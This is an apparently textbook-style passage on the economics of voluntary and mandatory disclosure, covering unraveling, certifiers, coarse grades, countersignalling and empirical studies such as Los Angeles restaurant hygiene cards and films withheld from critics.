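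Smith suggests that disclosure costs better explain silence when a manager clearly has the information. Doubt about whether the manager has it fits drug trials better, because investors don't know when trial results arrive. Neither explanation fits earnings forecasts very well, because it is hard to believe that a firm knows nothing useful about its own earnings, and managers often volunteer unfavorable forecasts.

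The remedy also depends on why sellers stay silent. When cost is the obstacle, cheaper proof lowers the threshold for disclosure, but it can also increase sellers' total spending. When proof costs 40, a fifth of sellers buy it and spending averages 8 per good. When the cost falls to 25, half of them buy it and the average rises to 12.5.

When sellers can stay silent because buyers doubt that they have evidence, lowering disclosure costs does nothing, because disclosure is already free. It would help more to show buyers which sellers have evidence, for instance through a public record of whose goods have been tested. Buyers would then treat a listed seller's silence with the full scepticism that drives unraveling.

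Penalties can also reduce concealment if hidden evidence sometimes comes to light. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, mention the $70 million fine that US road-safety regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In the running example with *q* at 0.75, an expected penalty of 10 for hiding evidence lowers the threshold from 33 to 24. Ending concealment would take an expected penalty of 50, because if nobody hid anything, buyers would again pay a silent seller 50.

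### Several pieces of evidence

A seller often has many results and can choose which to show. Hyun Song Shin studied this in 1994 and 2003. Suppose a firm has ten projects, each equally likely to succeed and be worth 10 or to fail and be worth nothing. The manager learns each outcome with probability 0.75, and investors don't know which outcomes he has learned. He reports the successes and leaves out the failures.

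Investors allow for this. Any given project has a 12.5 percent chance of having succeeded without the manager knowing, and a 50 percent chance of having failed. An unreported project therefore has a 12.5/62.5, or one in five, chance of being a success, and investors value it at 2. Each reported success raises the firm's value by 8. If the manager learned only half the outcomes, an unreported project would be worth 3.3 and a reported success would add only 6.7. Verrecchia, discussing Shin's 1994 analysis, says that the strength of the price response to a disclosure shows how credible investors think the disclosure is.

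A manager with few successes to report also leaves investors more uncertain. Investors must guess about eight of ten projects when the manager reports two successes, but only two when the manager reports eight.

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to disclose one piece of information must also consider that he may soon learn, and perhaps disclose, another.

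### Several senders

Milgrom and Roberts found that a rival with opposed interests can protect a naive buyer. Kartik and colleagues asked whether more senders also mean more disclosure when the receiver is sophisticated. In their model, each sender may or may not have evidence about the same question, the senders' evidence is independent, and each wants to push the receiver's belief up or down. If disclosing and concealing are both free, a sender uses the same threshold for disclosure whether or not there are other senders.

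Disclosure costs change this because, when two people disagree, each expects new information to move the other, on average, towards their own view.

Suppose a sender wants investors to be optimistic about a drug that she privately thinks has a 50 percent chance of working. If she stays silent, investors will put the chance at 40 percent. Disclosing her evidence would raise their estimate to 50 percent, but the cost to her equals the value of those 10 percentage points, so she is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Now add a second sender who will reveal the truth half the time. If she stays silent, she expects investors' estimate to average 50 percent when he reveals the truth and to stay at 40 percent when he doesn't, for an overall average of 45 percent. Disclosing would now gain her only 5 percentage points on average, which is less than it costs her, so she stays silent.

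A penalty for concealment has the opposite effect. Suppose disclosure would leave investors at 50 percent and silence would leave them at 60 percent, but the first sender expects a 10-point penalty for hiding what she knows. The second sender lowers the figure she expects from silence to 55 percent. Concealment now gains her only 5 points, which is less than the penalty, so she discloses.

When disclosure is costly, each sender discloses less if the others disclose more. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off, even if the two senders have opposing interests. Lower disclosure costs can also hurt the receiver when there are several senders, although they would help if there were only one.

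### Good news that looks bad

People sometimes withhold good news that would cost nothing to prove. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2005) explain this with an example of university instructors whose quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. All those above 33 have a doctorate. They can prove that they have one, but not how good they are. Each student also forms an impression of the instructor, and an instructor of quality 70 has a 70 percent chance of making a good impression.

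If nobody mentions a doctorate, students estimate an instructor's quality at 67 after a good impression and 33 after a bad one. The weakest instructor with a doctorate then expects an average estimate of 44, and the best expects 67. The weakest has the most to gain from calling herself "Dr", so a student who unexpectedly hears the title may conclude that she is the weakest, with a quality of 33. If students would draw that conclusion, nobody uses the title, because every instructor with a doctorate expects an estimate of at least 44 by staying silent. When impressions work this way, silence can last only if more than half of instructors have a doctorate.

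The argument relies on students attributing an unexpected disclosure to the weakest type who could have made it. If they thought every instructor with a doctorate was equally likely to mention it, all of those instructors would. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone with a doctorate discloses it. *False modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2020), the published version of the paper, shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the standard is hard enough to meet or the grades are fine enough. This kind of modesty would not last in the running example, where a seller can prove her exact quality.

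Harbaugh and To tested the idea using voicemail greetings and course syllabi from the economics departments of California's two public university systems. Professors in departments with doctoral programmes, where a doctorate is less remarkable, were significantly less likely to use a title. More informal manners in those departments could also explain this.

People who fear looking too eager may be better off if someone else discloses their good news or the law requires them to disclose it. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grades in 1998, and a high proportion had an A. Rick Harbaugh and Ted To suggest that even these restaurants may have had reason not to post their grades voluntarily, because the worst restaurants with an A had the most to gain from showing it, and a restaurant that posted its grade could be mistaken for one of them.

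## What firms and people disclose in practice

Complete unraveling is rare in real markets. Sellers may stay silent because proof is costly, because buyers can't be sure the sellers have any, or because buyers aren't sceptical enough of silence. In each case the silent sellers are mostly those with low-quality goods, so researchers can't identify the cause just from who discloses. They can learn more from what buyers pay. Buyers pay silent sellers the right amount on average if the cause is the cost of proof or doubt about whether sellers have it, but overpay them if the cause is too little scepticism.

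### Salad dressing

Until the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect, food makers could choose whether to print a nutrition label. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressing using labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. While labelling was voluntary, every low-fat dressing had a label and most higher-fat ones did not.

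Unraveling was therefore incomplete. Mathios found that the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, whereas complete unraveling would have left only the highest-fat dressings unlabelled. Once labels became compulsory, sales of the highest-fat dressings fell significantly.

Doubt about whether manufacturers have evidence is an unlikely explanation, because shoppers can assume that a manufacturer knows its own recipe. Even a small labelling cost would leave some dressings unlabelled, and a sceptical shopper would assume that each had the average fat content of that group. She would then underestimate the fat in the fattest ones and buy less of them when she saw the label. This reaction therefore doesn't show that shoppers had been too trusting. To show that, one would need evidence that they underestimated the fat in unlabelled dressings on average.

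### The Los Angeles hygiene cards

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, introduced in 1998, are a better-known case of compulsory disclosure. The county had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put grade cards in restaurant windows.

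Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection scores and confidential sales-tax records to follow 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B.

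Higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders. They concluded that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

Jin and Leslie could also test for unraveling, because cities within the county adopted the rule at different times. Until a city adopted it, restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to display it. Hygiene differed only slightly between mandatory and voluntary display, as one would expect if restaurants disclose voluntarily once they have a standard way to do it. But Jin and Leslie warn that the small difference may instead reflect restaurants' expectation that the rule would reach them soon. By the end of 1998, 80 percent of the restaurants in their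 sample were in cities that had adopted it.

After the health finding, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The three researchers had wanted to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of grading in a randomised trial around Seattle. But admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent reduction would have been hard to detect, and they wondered why a reduction of that size had been detectable in Los Angeles.

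They reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness. The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch. Illness was already falling throughout the region when the grade cards were introduced. In 1998, reported salmonella fell from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, and from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles.

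Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced cards in 1998. They estimated that these imaginary cards reduced admissions by about a quarter, much the same as their estimate for the real cards in Los Angeles. They also found a fault in the statistical model, which assumed that outside Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend over time. When they dropped that assumption and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect of the cards disappeared.

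In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the comparison that matters if the outbreak explains the decline.

The cards may still have prevented some illness. Ho and colleagues note in the working-paper version of their study that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, but without the hospital evidence, it is harder to tell whether restaurants became cleaner or inspectors graded more generously. Either way, the revenue finding suggests that diners respond to a grade they can see.

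How prominently a grade appears also seems to matter. In a San Francisco study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to those for higher-scoring ones. A "hygiene alert" shown only on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent.

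### Health plans

Disclosure costs are easier to see in American health insurance. Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are insurers that typically pay only for care from doctors they have contracts with. In the 1990s many people suspected them of providing poor care. An independent body began accrediting them in 1991, and Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, studied 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 for preparation, and the accrediting body published the outcome even if it rejected the applicant. By the end of 1998 only 36 percent of HMOs had applied, although those HMOs covered 69 percent of patients.

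The fees cannot be the whole explanation. From 1996 the same body invited HMOs to take part in a public report on measures such as cancer screening and patient satisfaction. It charged no fee, but only about 30 percent took part each year. HMOs still had to bear the cost of information systems to collect the data from their doctors. Jin found that HMOs were more likely to take part if they were larger or older, or if they worked with organised groups of doctors, as one would expect if this cost mattered.

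Customers' doubt about whether a silent HMO has collected the data might also protect it. But some silent HMOs did have the data, and *Competition and health plan performance* (Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues, 2005) found that their scores were significantly worse than those of HMOs that made their results public. At least some silent HMOs therefore had worse results to hide.

Jin's main finding was that each additional competitor made an HMO about 10 percent less likely to make its first application for accreditation. In the simplest unraveling model, the number of competitors has no effect on whether a seller discloses. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one applicant, and had their first one sooner, but they were less likely to have every HMO apply.

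Jin argues that HMOs used disclosure to differentiate themselves. If customers see two accredited insurers as much the same, they must compete on price, so one insurer may do better by leaving accreditation to its rival and attracting a different kind of customer. Jin cautions that she shows only a correlation. HMOs that disclose may, for example, prefer to enter markets with few competitors.

### When the best stay silent

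In some markets the best sellers don't disclose, even though everyone with evidence above the disclosure threshold should still do so if fixed costs or doubt about whether a seller has evidence is what stops unraveling.

Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the websites of 240 American business schools in spring 2012 to see which rankings they mentioned. About 65 percent mentioned at least one. Schools that *U.S. News* ranked between 26 and 50 were 66 percentage points more likely to mention a major ranking than the top ten. For schools ranked below 75, the gap was just over 30 points.

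Luca and Smith interpret this as *countersignalling*, in which the best types withhold good news to distinguish themselves from middling types who need to show it. A middling school mentions its ranking so that applicants won't mistake it for a poor one. A top school can rely on its reputation, and it shows its confidence in that reputation by staying silent. A simpler possibility is that applicants already know which schools are at the top. Luca and Smith found that schools with more mentions in the *New York Times* were less likely to display rankings, which fits both explanations.

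Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found a similar pattern among restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona. From October 2011, inspectors on unannounced visits asked the manager, before inspecting, whether the county should post a letter grade online. Managers agreed in 58 percent of about 65,000 inspections. Restaurants with an A disclosed more often than those with a B, which disclosed more often than those with a C or D. But among restaurants with an A, the ones with the fewest violations disclosed less often than the others. In 49 percent of refusals, the restaurant would have received an A.

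Doubt about whether evidence existed can't explain these refusals, because the county's website showed "not participating" beside the inspection, and anyone willing to click through to the list of violations could work out the grade. Practical difficulties may explain some of them, since the manager might be away when the inspector came. Managers also had to decide before they knew the result, so a cautious one might refuse for fear of a bad grade.

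Neither explanation easily accounts for why some of the best restaurants don't disclose. Bederson and colleagues found that, among restaurants with an A, those with better Yelp records and better past inspections were less likely to disclose. Restaurants with lower grades showed no such pattern. They concluded that the best restaurants were countersignalling, although diners' inattention and other factors explained some of the variation.

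The business schools were also selective about what they disclosed. None of the top 50 mentioned being on the *Princeton Review*'s unranked list of good programmes, but 30 percent of the schools unranked by *U.S. News* did. Among schools that mentioned a ranking, 72 percent left out useful details. A school in 20th place might call itself "top 20", and one with a high regional ranking might call itself "top-ranked" without naming the region. Both statements are true, but readers have to be sceptical to interpret them correctly.

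### Films withheld from critics

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but they sometimes make critics wait until the public can see it. This practice, known as cold opening, is an unusually good test of whether buyers are sceptical enough when sellers withhold information.

An early version of *To Review or Not to Review?* explains why the other causes fit films badly. A screening for critics costs thousands of dollars, while the median film in the sample cost $35 million to make. Studios also know roughly how good their films are, because they nearly always show them to test audiences first. In this version's data, from 2000 to mid-2006, withheld films averaged a critics' score of 25 out of 100, compared with 48 for all films, and none scored above 55. Moviegoers therefore had good reason to treat a missing review as bad news.

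Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics before release earned 10 to 30 percent more at the American box office than reviewed films of similar quality. Disclosure costs and doubt would not produce this result, because sceptical moviegoers would still judge withheld films correctly on average.

The early version has two more pieces of evidence that moviegoers were misled. Fans rated withheld films 0.4 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable reviewed films, which suggests that they had expected something better. The premium was also absent from video rentals and from cinemas in Britain and Mexico, where films usually arrived after word of their quality had spread.

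Studios may, however, be withholding the kinds of film that would have done well anyway. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, a companion paper by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), reports no evidence that the relationship is causal. With data up to 2009 and a control for advertising, the opening-weekend premium was about 35 percent from 2006 onwards, but only 6 percent and statistically insignificant before then.

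The researchers also estimated how many rounds of the unraveling argument moviegoers follow. Someone who follows none assumes that a withheld film is of average quality. In the early version, moviegoers followed slightly more than one round on average, while studios behaved as if moviegoers followed about eight. If moviegoers were that trusting, studios could have profited by withholding many more films. Studios may have begun to learn this, because the share of films they withheld rose from about 6 percent in 2000–2005 to 18 percent in 2006–2009.

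### Laboratory experiments

In the laboratory, experimenters can make disclosure free and tell the receiver that the sender has evidence. If senders still gain by staying silent, the remaining explanation is that receivers aren't sceptical enough or that senders don't expect them to be.

One of the first experiments also concerned films. Distributors used to ask cinemas to bid for the right to show films that the cinemas had not seen. In *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) had sellers choose whether to reveal an item's quality before buyers bid for it. Unraveling emerged only as the participants repeated the game.

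In *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a simpler two-player game. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 after silence, so every sender with a higher number would reveal it.

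Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. The experimenters also asked both players what they expected. Senders' expectations about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. Receivers mostly guessed in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was believing the hidden numbers were higher than they were.

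Feedback may explain why the two experiments turned out differently. Bidders who keep overpaying for unseen items can learn to distrust sellers who disclose nothing. Someone choosing a health plan or a business school gets much less practice, and a disappointed moviegoer may not connect the bad film with the missing review.

People who are required to disclose information can still mislead others if they can choose how to present it. In a later experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report their number truthfully but could present it as a long string of numbers for the receiver to add up. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time and profited from them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them.

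Senders with a lot of evidence can also mislead by choosing what to show. Suppose a seller has ten test results, each equally likely to be good or bad, and shows the buyer two. She can show two good ones 99 percent of the time, so a buyer who knows this should learn almost nothing from them. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina and colleagues (2024) had senders choose which pieces of evidence to show from a larger set, and found that selection often distorted communication more than concealment did. Most behaviour moved in the direction theory predicts, but some receivers didn't allow enough for the sender having picked the evidence.

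## Certifiers and coarse grades

Buyers find it hard to account for a seller's choice of what to disclose, and some sellers have no evidence to disclose. A town that issues a bond, for example, may be unable to prove that it will repay. In both cases a third party can help by examining the good and certifying what it finds. Credit-rating agencies, testing laboratories and property appraisers sell this service.

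A third party can also help someone who has proof but would lose by showing it. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies a worker who can prove to a firm that she is competent for a project. Once she does, the firm has no reason to pay her for the information. She does better by selling her proof in small instalments, and better still with a third party between her and the firm.

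### A certifier without competitors

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asked what a monopoly certifier would choose to reveal. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which fixes what it will publish about each quality it might find. Each seller knows her own quality but can't prove it, and decides whether to pay. If she pays, the certifier measures the quality exactly and publishes what the rule prescribes. Buyers then bid, knowing the rule and the fee.

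If the certifier in the running example publishes exact scores, its fee works like any other disclosure cost, so sellers pay it if their quality is more than twice the fee. The certifier earns the most by charging 25, which half of the sellers pay, giving it 12.5 per good on the market.

The certifier may instead announce only which goods pass. With a pass mark of 60, goods that pass are worth 80 on average and the rest are worth 30. With a pass mark of 20, the averages are 60 and 10. The difference is 50 wherever the mark lies, so the certifier can always charge 50, and a lower mark brings in more customers. Its revenue, averaged over all goods, is 20 per good with a mark of 60 and 40 with a mark of 20.

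The most profitable mark is therefore the lowest one, at which a certificate reveals only that the seller took the test. Every seller buys a certificate, and a tested good sells for 50, the average quality, as it would without a certifier. But buyers assume that an untested good is worthless, so each seller will pay up to 50 for a certificate. The certifier takes the entire gain from trade, and buyers learn nothing about quality. Their assumption about untested goods is reasonable because, with a pass mark of 1, only sellers with quality below 1 would lack a certificate.

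Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that an empty certificate is most profitable only if goods would sell efficiently without certification. Suppose keeping the good is worth 80 percent of its quality to the seller, so nothing sells without proof of quality. An empty certificate would be useless because the best sellers would still refuse the average price. Exact scores at a fee of 10 would attract every seller above 50 and earn the certifier 5 per good.

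They add that Lizzeri's certifier must charge the same fee for every certificate. If it could charge each seller a fifth of her certified quality, it would do best to publish every score. All the goods would sell, and the certifier would collect the full gain of 10.

Quality is fixed in these examples. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose quality and found that a certifier gives her more reason to make a good product. Quality is still lower than it would be if buyers could observe it themselves.

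### What competition changes

Suppose one certifier sells the empty certificate for 50 and a rival sells exact scores for 20. A seller of quality 90 keeps 70 if she goes to the rival and nothing if she stays. As the best sellers leave, the average quality of those who still buy the empty certificate falls, which gives the next best a reason to leave too. If the certifiers then undercut each other until testing is nearly free, almost every seller buys an exact score. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full revelation in this way.

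Coarse grades can also make a certifier more honest. In *Information reliability and welfare*, Goel and Thakor model a credit-rating agency that cares about both issuers and investors. The agency would like to exaggerate a little, but prefers the truth to a large exaggeration. On a fine scale, it would raise every rating slightly. If there are only a few broad categories, the smallest possible exaggeration is a whole category, which is more than the agency wants, so it rates honestly. They also find that competition between agencies can make the categories even broader.

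### When a pass tells buyers more than a score

Many certifiers don't seek profit, so it can't be the only reason for vague certificates. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) report in *Coarse Grades* that nonprofits ran 209 of the 363 environmental labelling schemes in a 2009 index. They asked what a certifier would publish if its only aim were to make buyers' estimates of quality as accurate as possible.

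In their model, applying for certification takes every seller the same time and trouble. Suppose this time and trouble is worth 40 in the running example. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply, and buyers know only that the rest are below 80.

If the certifier instead announces only whether quality exceeds 50, goods that pass sell for 75 and the others for 25. Passing raises the price by 50, which is more than the cost of 40, so every seller above 50 applies. This includes a seller of quality 55, who wouldn't pay 40 for a score of 55.

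An "honours" scheme does better than either. The certifier gives exact scores above 80 and a plain pass between 40 and 80. A pass is worth 60 and no certificate is worth 20, so the difference of 40 just covers the cost of applying. The sellers who would have sought an exact score still get one, and those between 40 and 80 now apply too.

The table shows how much of the buyers' uncertainty remains under each scheme, measured by the average squared error of their estimates. Without certification, the figure would be 100 percent.

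| Cost of applying | Exact scores | Pass mark of 50 | Honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 51% | 25% | 13% |

Pass-fail grading beats exact scores only if applying costs more than about 31. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that if applying costs anything, exact scores are never the best scheme, whatever the distribution of quality. Adding a narrow pass band just below the sellers who get exact scores gives buyers more information about the large group at the bottom, with very little loss of precision. The best scheme is always either pass-fail or honours.

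If certification cost 40 and high quality were common enough to make the average 67, no seller would pay for an exact score, because even the best would gain only 33 from it. Most sellers would still pay to be certified against a low pass mark, because buyers would expect very low quality from a good that had not passed.

This theory predicts coarse grades where certifiers need sellers' cooperation and fine ones where they don't. Among labels from developed countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found exact or fine grades on only 5 of 174 voluntary labels but on all 5 compulsory ones. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five compulsory labels are a very small comparison group, and governments may have other reasons for wanting exact figures.

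### Schools that blur transcripts

Schools grade their students and also want them to get good jobs. In *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010) note that Stanford's business school doesn't reveal grades to employers, and that MIT leaves pluses and minuses off its official transcripts. Nearly 40 percent of American high schools don't disclose class rank to colleges.

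In one of their examples, half of schools are ordinary, with student abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half are weak, with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 50. Jobs range evenly from 0 to 100 in desirability, and the best jobs go to the students employers expect to be most able. If every school fully reveals its students' abilities, a student of ability 50 gets a job of desirability 75, because three quarters of students are less able. Students of ability 0 and 100 get jobs of 0 and 100. Students at ordinary schools get jobs averaging 62.5.

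Now suppose that a single ordinary school stops disclosing grades. Employers expect each of its students to have an ability of 50, so each student gets a job of 75. The school's best students lose up to 25, but its worst students gain up to 75.

The other ordinary schools have the same incentive, but they can't all gain that much, because the number of good jobs is fixed. In equilibrium they blur their transcripts only partly. Their average job is then 66.7, and the average at the weak schools falls from 37.5 to 33.3. The ordinary schools gain even though employers are right on average about every transcript they read.

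Whether a school gains by blurring grades depends on the mix of students. If all schools are ordinary, or if half are ordinary and the other half are better, no school gains by hiding anything.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz show that if schools reveal more than the equilibrium amount, some students and employers will prefer to agree on a job before all the grades are in, so forcing schools to reveal more could backfire. American judges once interviewed law students for clerkships at the start of the second of their three years, when only a third of the grades existed.

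### Who designs the test

In DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, a seller who doesn't know her quality privately chooses her own test. The test may fail to produce a result, so she can hide a bad result by claiming that she has none.

Suppose buyers expect the seller to use a certain test and would pay 33 when she stayed silent about the result. If they knew she had used a second test, they would pay only 25 when she stayed silent. She can secretly switch to the second test, stay silent when its results are bad, and get 33 for goods worth 25 on average. Buyers anticipate this, so in equilibrium she uses the test for which silence is worth the least. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the *minimum principle*.

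The seller gains nothing from finer detail about the results she shows, because the price she gets when she stays silent depends only on which results she hides. Suppose a test of exact quality works three times in four. The price after silence is then 33.3, as in the earlier example of doubt about evidence. A test that shows only whether quality exceeds 33.3 leads to the same price after silence, so she will use this simpler test if it is cheaper.

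But that pass mark is too low to inform buyers well. Goods that pass sell for 66.7, including one of quality 34, whose value is much closer to the price buyers pay when a seller discloses nothing. Prices would track quality best with a pass mark of about 58. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore argue for minimum certification standards, which can also save money because fewer sellers take a harder test. A monopoly certifier charges a fee, so it sets a higher pass mark than sellers would choose and tests fewer of them.

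Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues (2022), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, asked how a certifier should sell tests to a seller who knows no more about her asset's value than the buyers do. Suppose the asset is worth 0 or 100 with even odds. Testing is free, and the seller pays only to show the result.

With a perfectly accurate test and a fee of 90, there are two equilibria, as in the earlier example of costly proof. In one, every owner of a valuable asset pays, and in the other, nobody does. A certifier that wants to be sure of its income must charge slightly less than 50, so that proof is worth buying even when an unproven asset sells for the average price. Half of sellers then pay, and the certifier earns about 25 per asset, averaged over all assets.

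The certifier can earn more by making the test less accurate. Suppose it gives a score of 75 to just under a ninth of the worthless assets and just under a third of the valuable ones. Three quarters of the assets with this score are valuable, so the score is not misleading. Owners with a score of 75 now pay too, and revenue rises to nearly 28. The best test has a continuous range of scores and earns nearly 32.

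The seller gets an average of 50 for the asset with or without the test, so the fees are a loss to her. She would rather not take the test, but she can't prove that she didn't, and buyers would suspect her of hiding a bad score. If the certifier had to publish every result, buyers would see that she had not taken the test, and she could keep the full 50. Ali and colleagues conclude that a certifier's profits are no evidence that its information benefits anyone else in the market.

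Credit ratings work in a similar way. Issuers have paid for them since the 1970s. They often get a preliminary rating first and usually owe the full fee only if they go ahead. American regulators reported in 2009 that investors don't know when an issuer has obtained a rating and decided not to use it.

### Should the buyer pay instead?

Stahl and Strausz found that buyers are less well informed when they pay for certification than when sellers do, even if the certifier is completely honest. Suppose 40 percent of sellers can make a good worth 100 at a cost of 55, and the rest have one worth 20 that costs nothing. The average good is worth 52, so without certification no one makes the better good.

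If sellers pay, the certifier charges 45. Only sellers of the better good buy certificates, so buyers learn the quality of every good, certified or not, and all the goods sell.

If buyers pay for the certificate, they learn nothing when it is missing, because they simply chose not to check. In equilibrium the better good sells for 60, and two thirds of the other sellers also ask 60. Buyers asked for 60 check the good two thirds of the time and walk away if it is worth 20. About 27 percent of goods therefore go unsold, although every one of them was worth selling.

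The certifier also profits from the buyers' doubt. It charges 20 for a check, and at that fee a product priced at 60 is equally likely to be high or low quality. If it charged 15, only 22 percent of low-quality sellers would bluff, but buyers would have less reason to check and the certifier would earn less. It earns the most when sellers pay for the check, which may be why that arrangement is so common.

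Regulators have also tried to change when the fee is due. A 2008 reform required rating agencies to charge issuers a fixed upfront fee for the review itself. *The Irrelevance of Fee Structures for Certification* argues that certifiers respond to such rules by changing what they disclose, so the rules affect how much buyers learn but not efficiency or profits. This holds only if certifiers are free to adjust their disclosure rules.

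### Trusting the certifier

Most of these models assume that the certifier measures honestly and keeps to its announced rule. But sellers have an incentive to bribe it. In the running example with a pass mark of 50, any seller who fails would pay up to 50 for a pass. Stahl and Strausz leave bribery out of their model, but they note that a low-quality seller would want to bribe the certifier whether she or the buyer pays for the test.

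According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars usually assume that certifiers stay reliable because they have a reputation to protect. A certifier does have more to lose than a seller who trades once, and buyers can compare its past grades with how the goods turned out. But an agency that depends on issuers for its income also has a reason to please them. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that investors take this into account, along with issuers' ability to hide bad ratings. Those investors treat a rating somewhat like a claim by the issuer, and have to consider the agency's motives. Anyone who relies on a chip maker to vouch for the program a machine is running has to consider the chip maker's motives too.

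How independent a certifier can be also depends on what it tests. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing organisation with state funding, used to order products from manufacturers. It found that they were tampering with the samples, so it now buys the products from shops. Stahl and Strausz point out that a rating agency cannot bypass the issuer of a complex security in this way, because it needs the issuer's own information to rate the security, whoever pays for the rating.

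## Disclosure duties and the incentive to find things out

A government can also order sellers to disclose what they know. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe how American disclosure laws spread after the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a response to exposés of the meat and patent-medicine industries. Later laws made companies publish financial statements (1934) and lenders reveal the full cost of a loan (1968).

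Grossman and Hart argued in 1980 that disclosure laws would change nothing if unraveling were complete, because sellers would already reveal everything. A duty to disclose can help only where unraveling fails, and even there it may discourage sellers from gathering evidence.

### When a duty improves on voluntary disclosure

A disclosure duty clearly helps buyers who infer nothing from a seller's silence and therefore overpay. Moviegoers who saw films that studios had withheld from critics may have been such buyers.

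Other buyers know what silence implies but can't understand the evidence. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, showed that sellers may not disclose voluntarily if too few customers can understand the disclosure. Suppose a good is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, the seller must charge everyone the same price, and only 40 percent of customers can understand a quality report. The others can't tell a good report from a bad one, so they will pay 50 whatever it contains. A seller with a good report could charge 100 and sell only to the 40 percent, but she earns more by charging everyone 50, which she can do without showing the report.

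If the law makes the seller publish the information, customers who can understand it buy only when the product is good. They still pay 50, so they gain 25 each on average. The other customers neither gain nor lose, because they pay 50 for goods worth 50 on average. The seller loses some sales of worthless goods. Fishman and Hagerty found the same winners and losers in their model, and they expect to see disclosure laws in markets where product information is hard to understand.

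A duty to disclose can also help sellers who have no evidence. In the earlier example, three quarters of sellers could prove their quality, and keeping the good was worth 80 percent of its quality to the seller. The other quarter couldn't sell, because buyers suspected them of hiding bad news. If everyone with evidence has to disclose it, silence shows only that a seller has none. Buyers will then pay a silent seller 50 for a good that she expects to be worth 40 to her, and every good sells. This works only if someone can find out who has evidence. Buyers usually can't, but Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that the state can compel testimony and demand documents.

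A fine for hiding evidence makes sellers hide less of it. But Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that when sellers must instead pay damages to the buyer, higher damages or a better chance of catching them makes them disclose less often. Suppose the buyer can expect to recover half of whatever he overpays because of hidden evidence. This partly insures him, so he will pay a silent seller more. If three quarters of sellers hold evidence, that price rises from 33 to 39, and so does the disclosure threshold.

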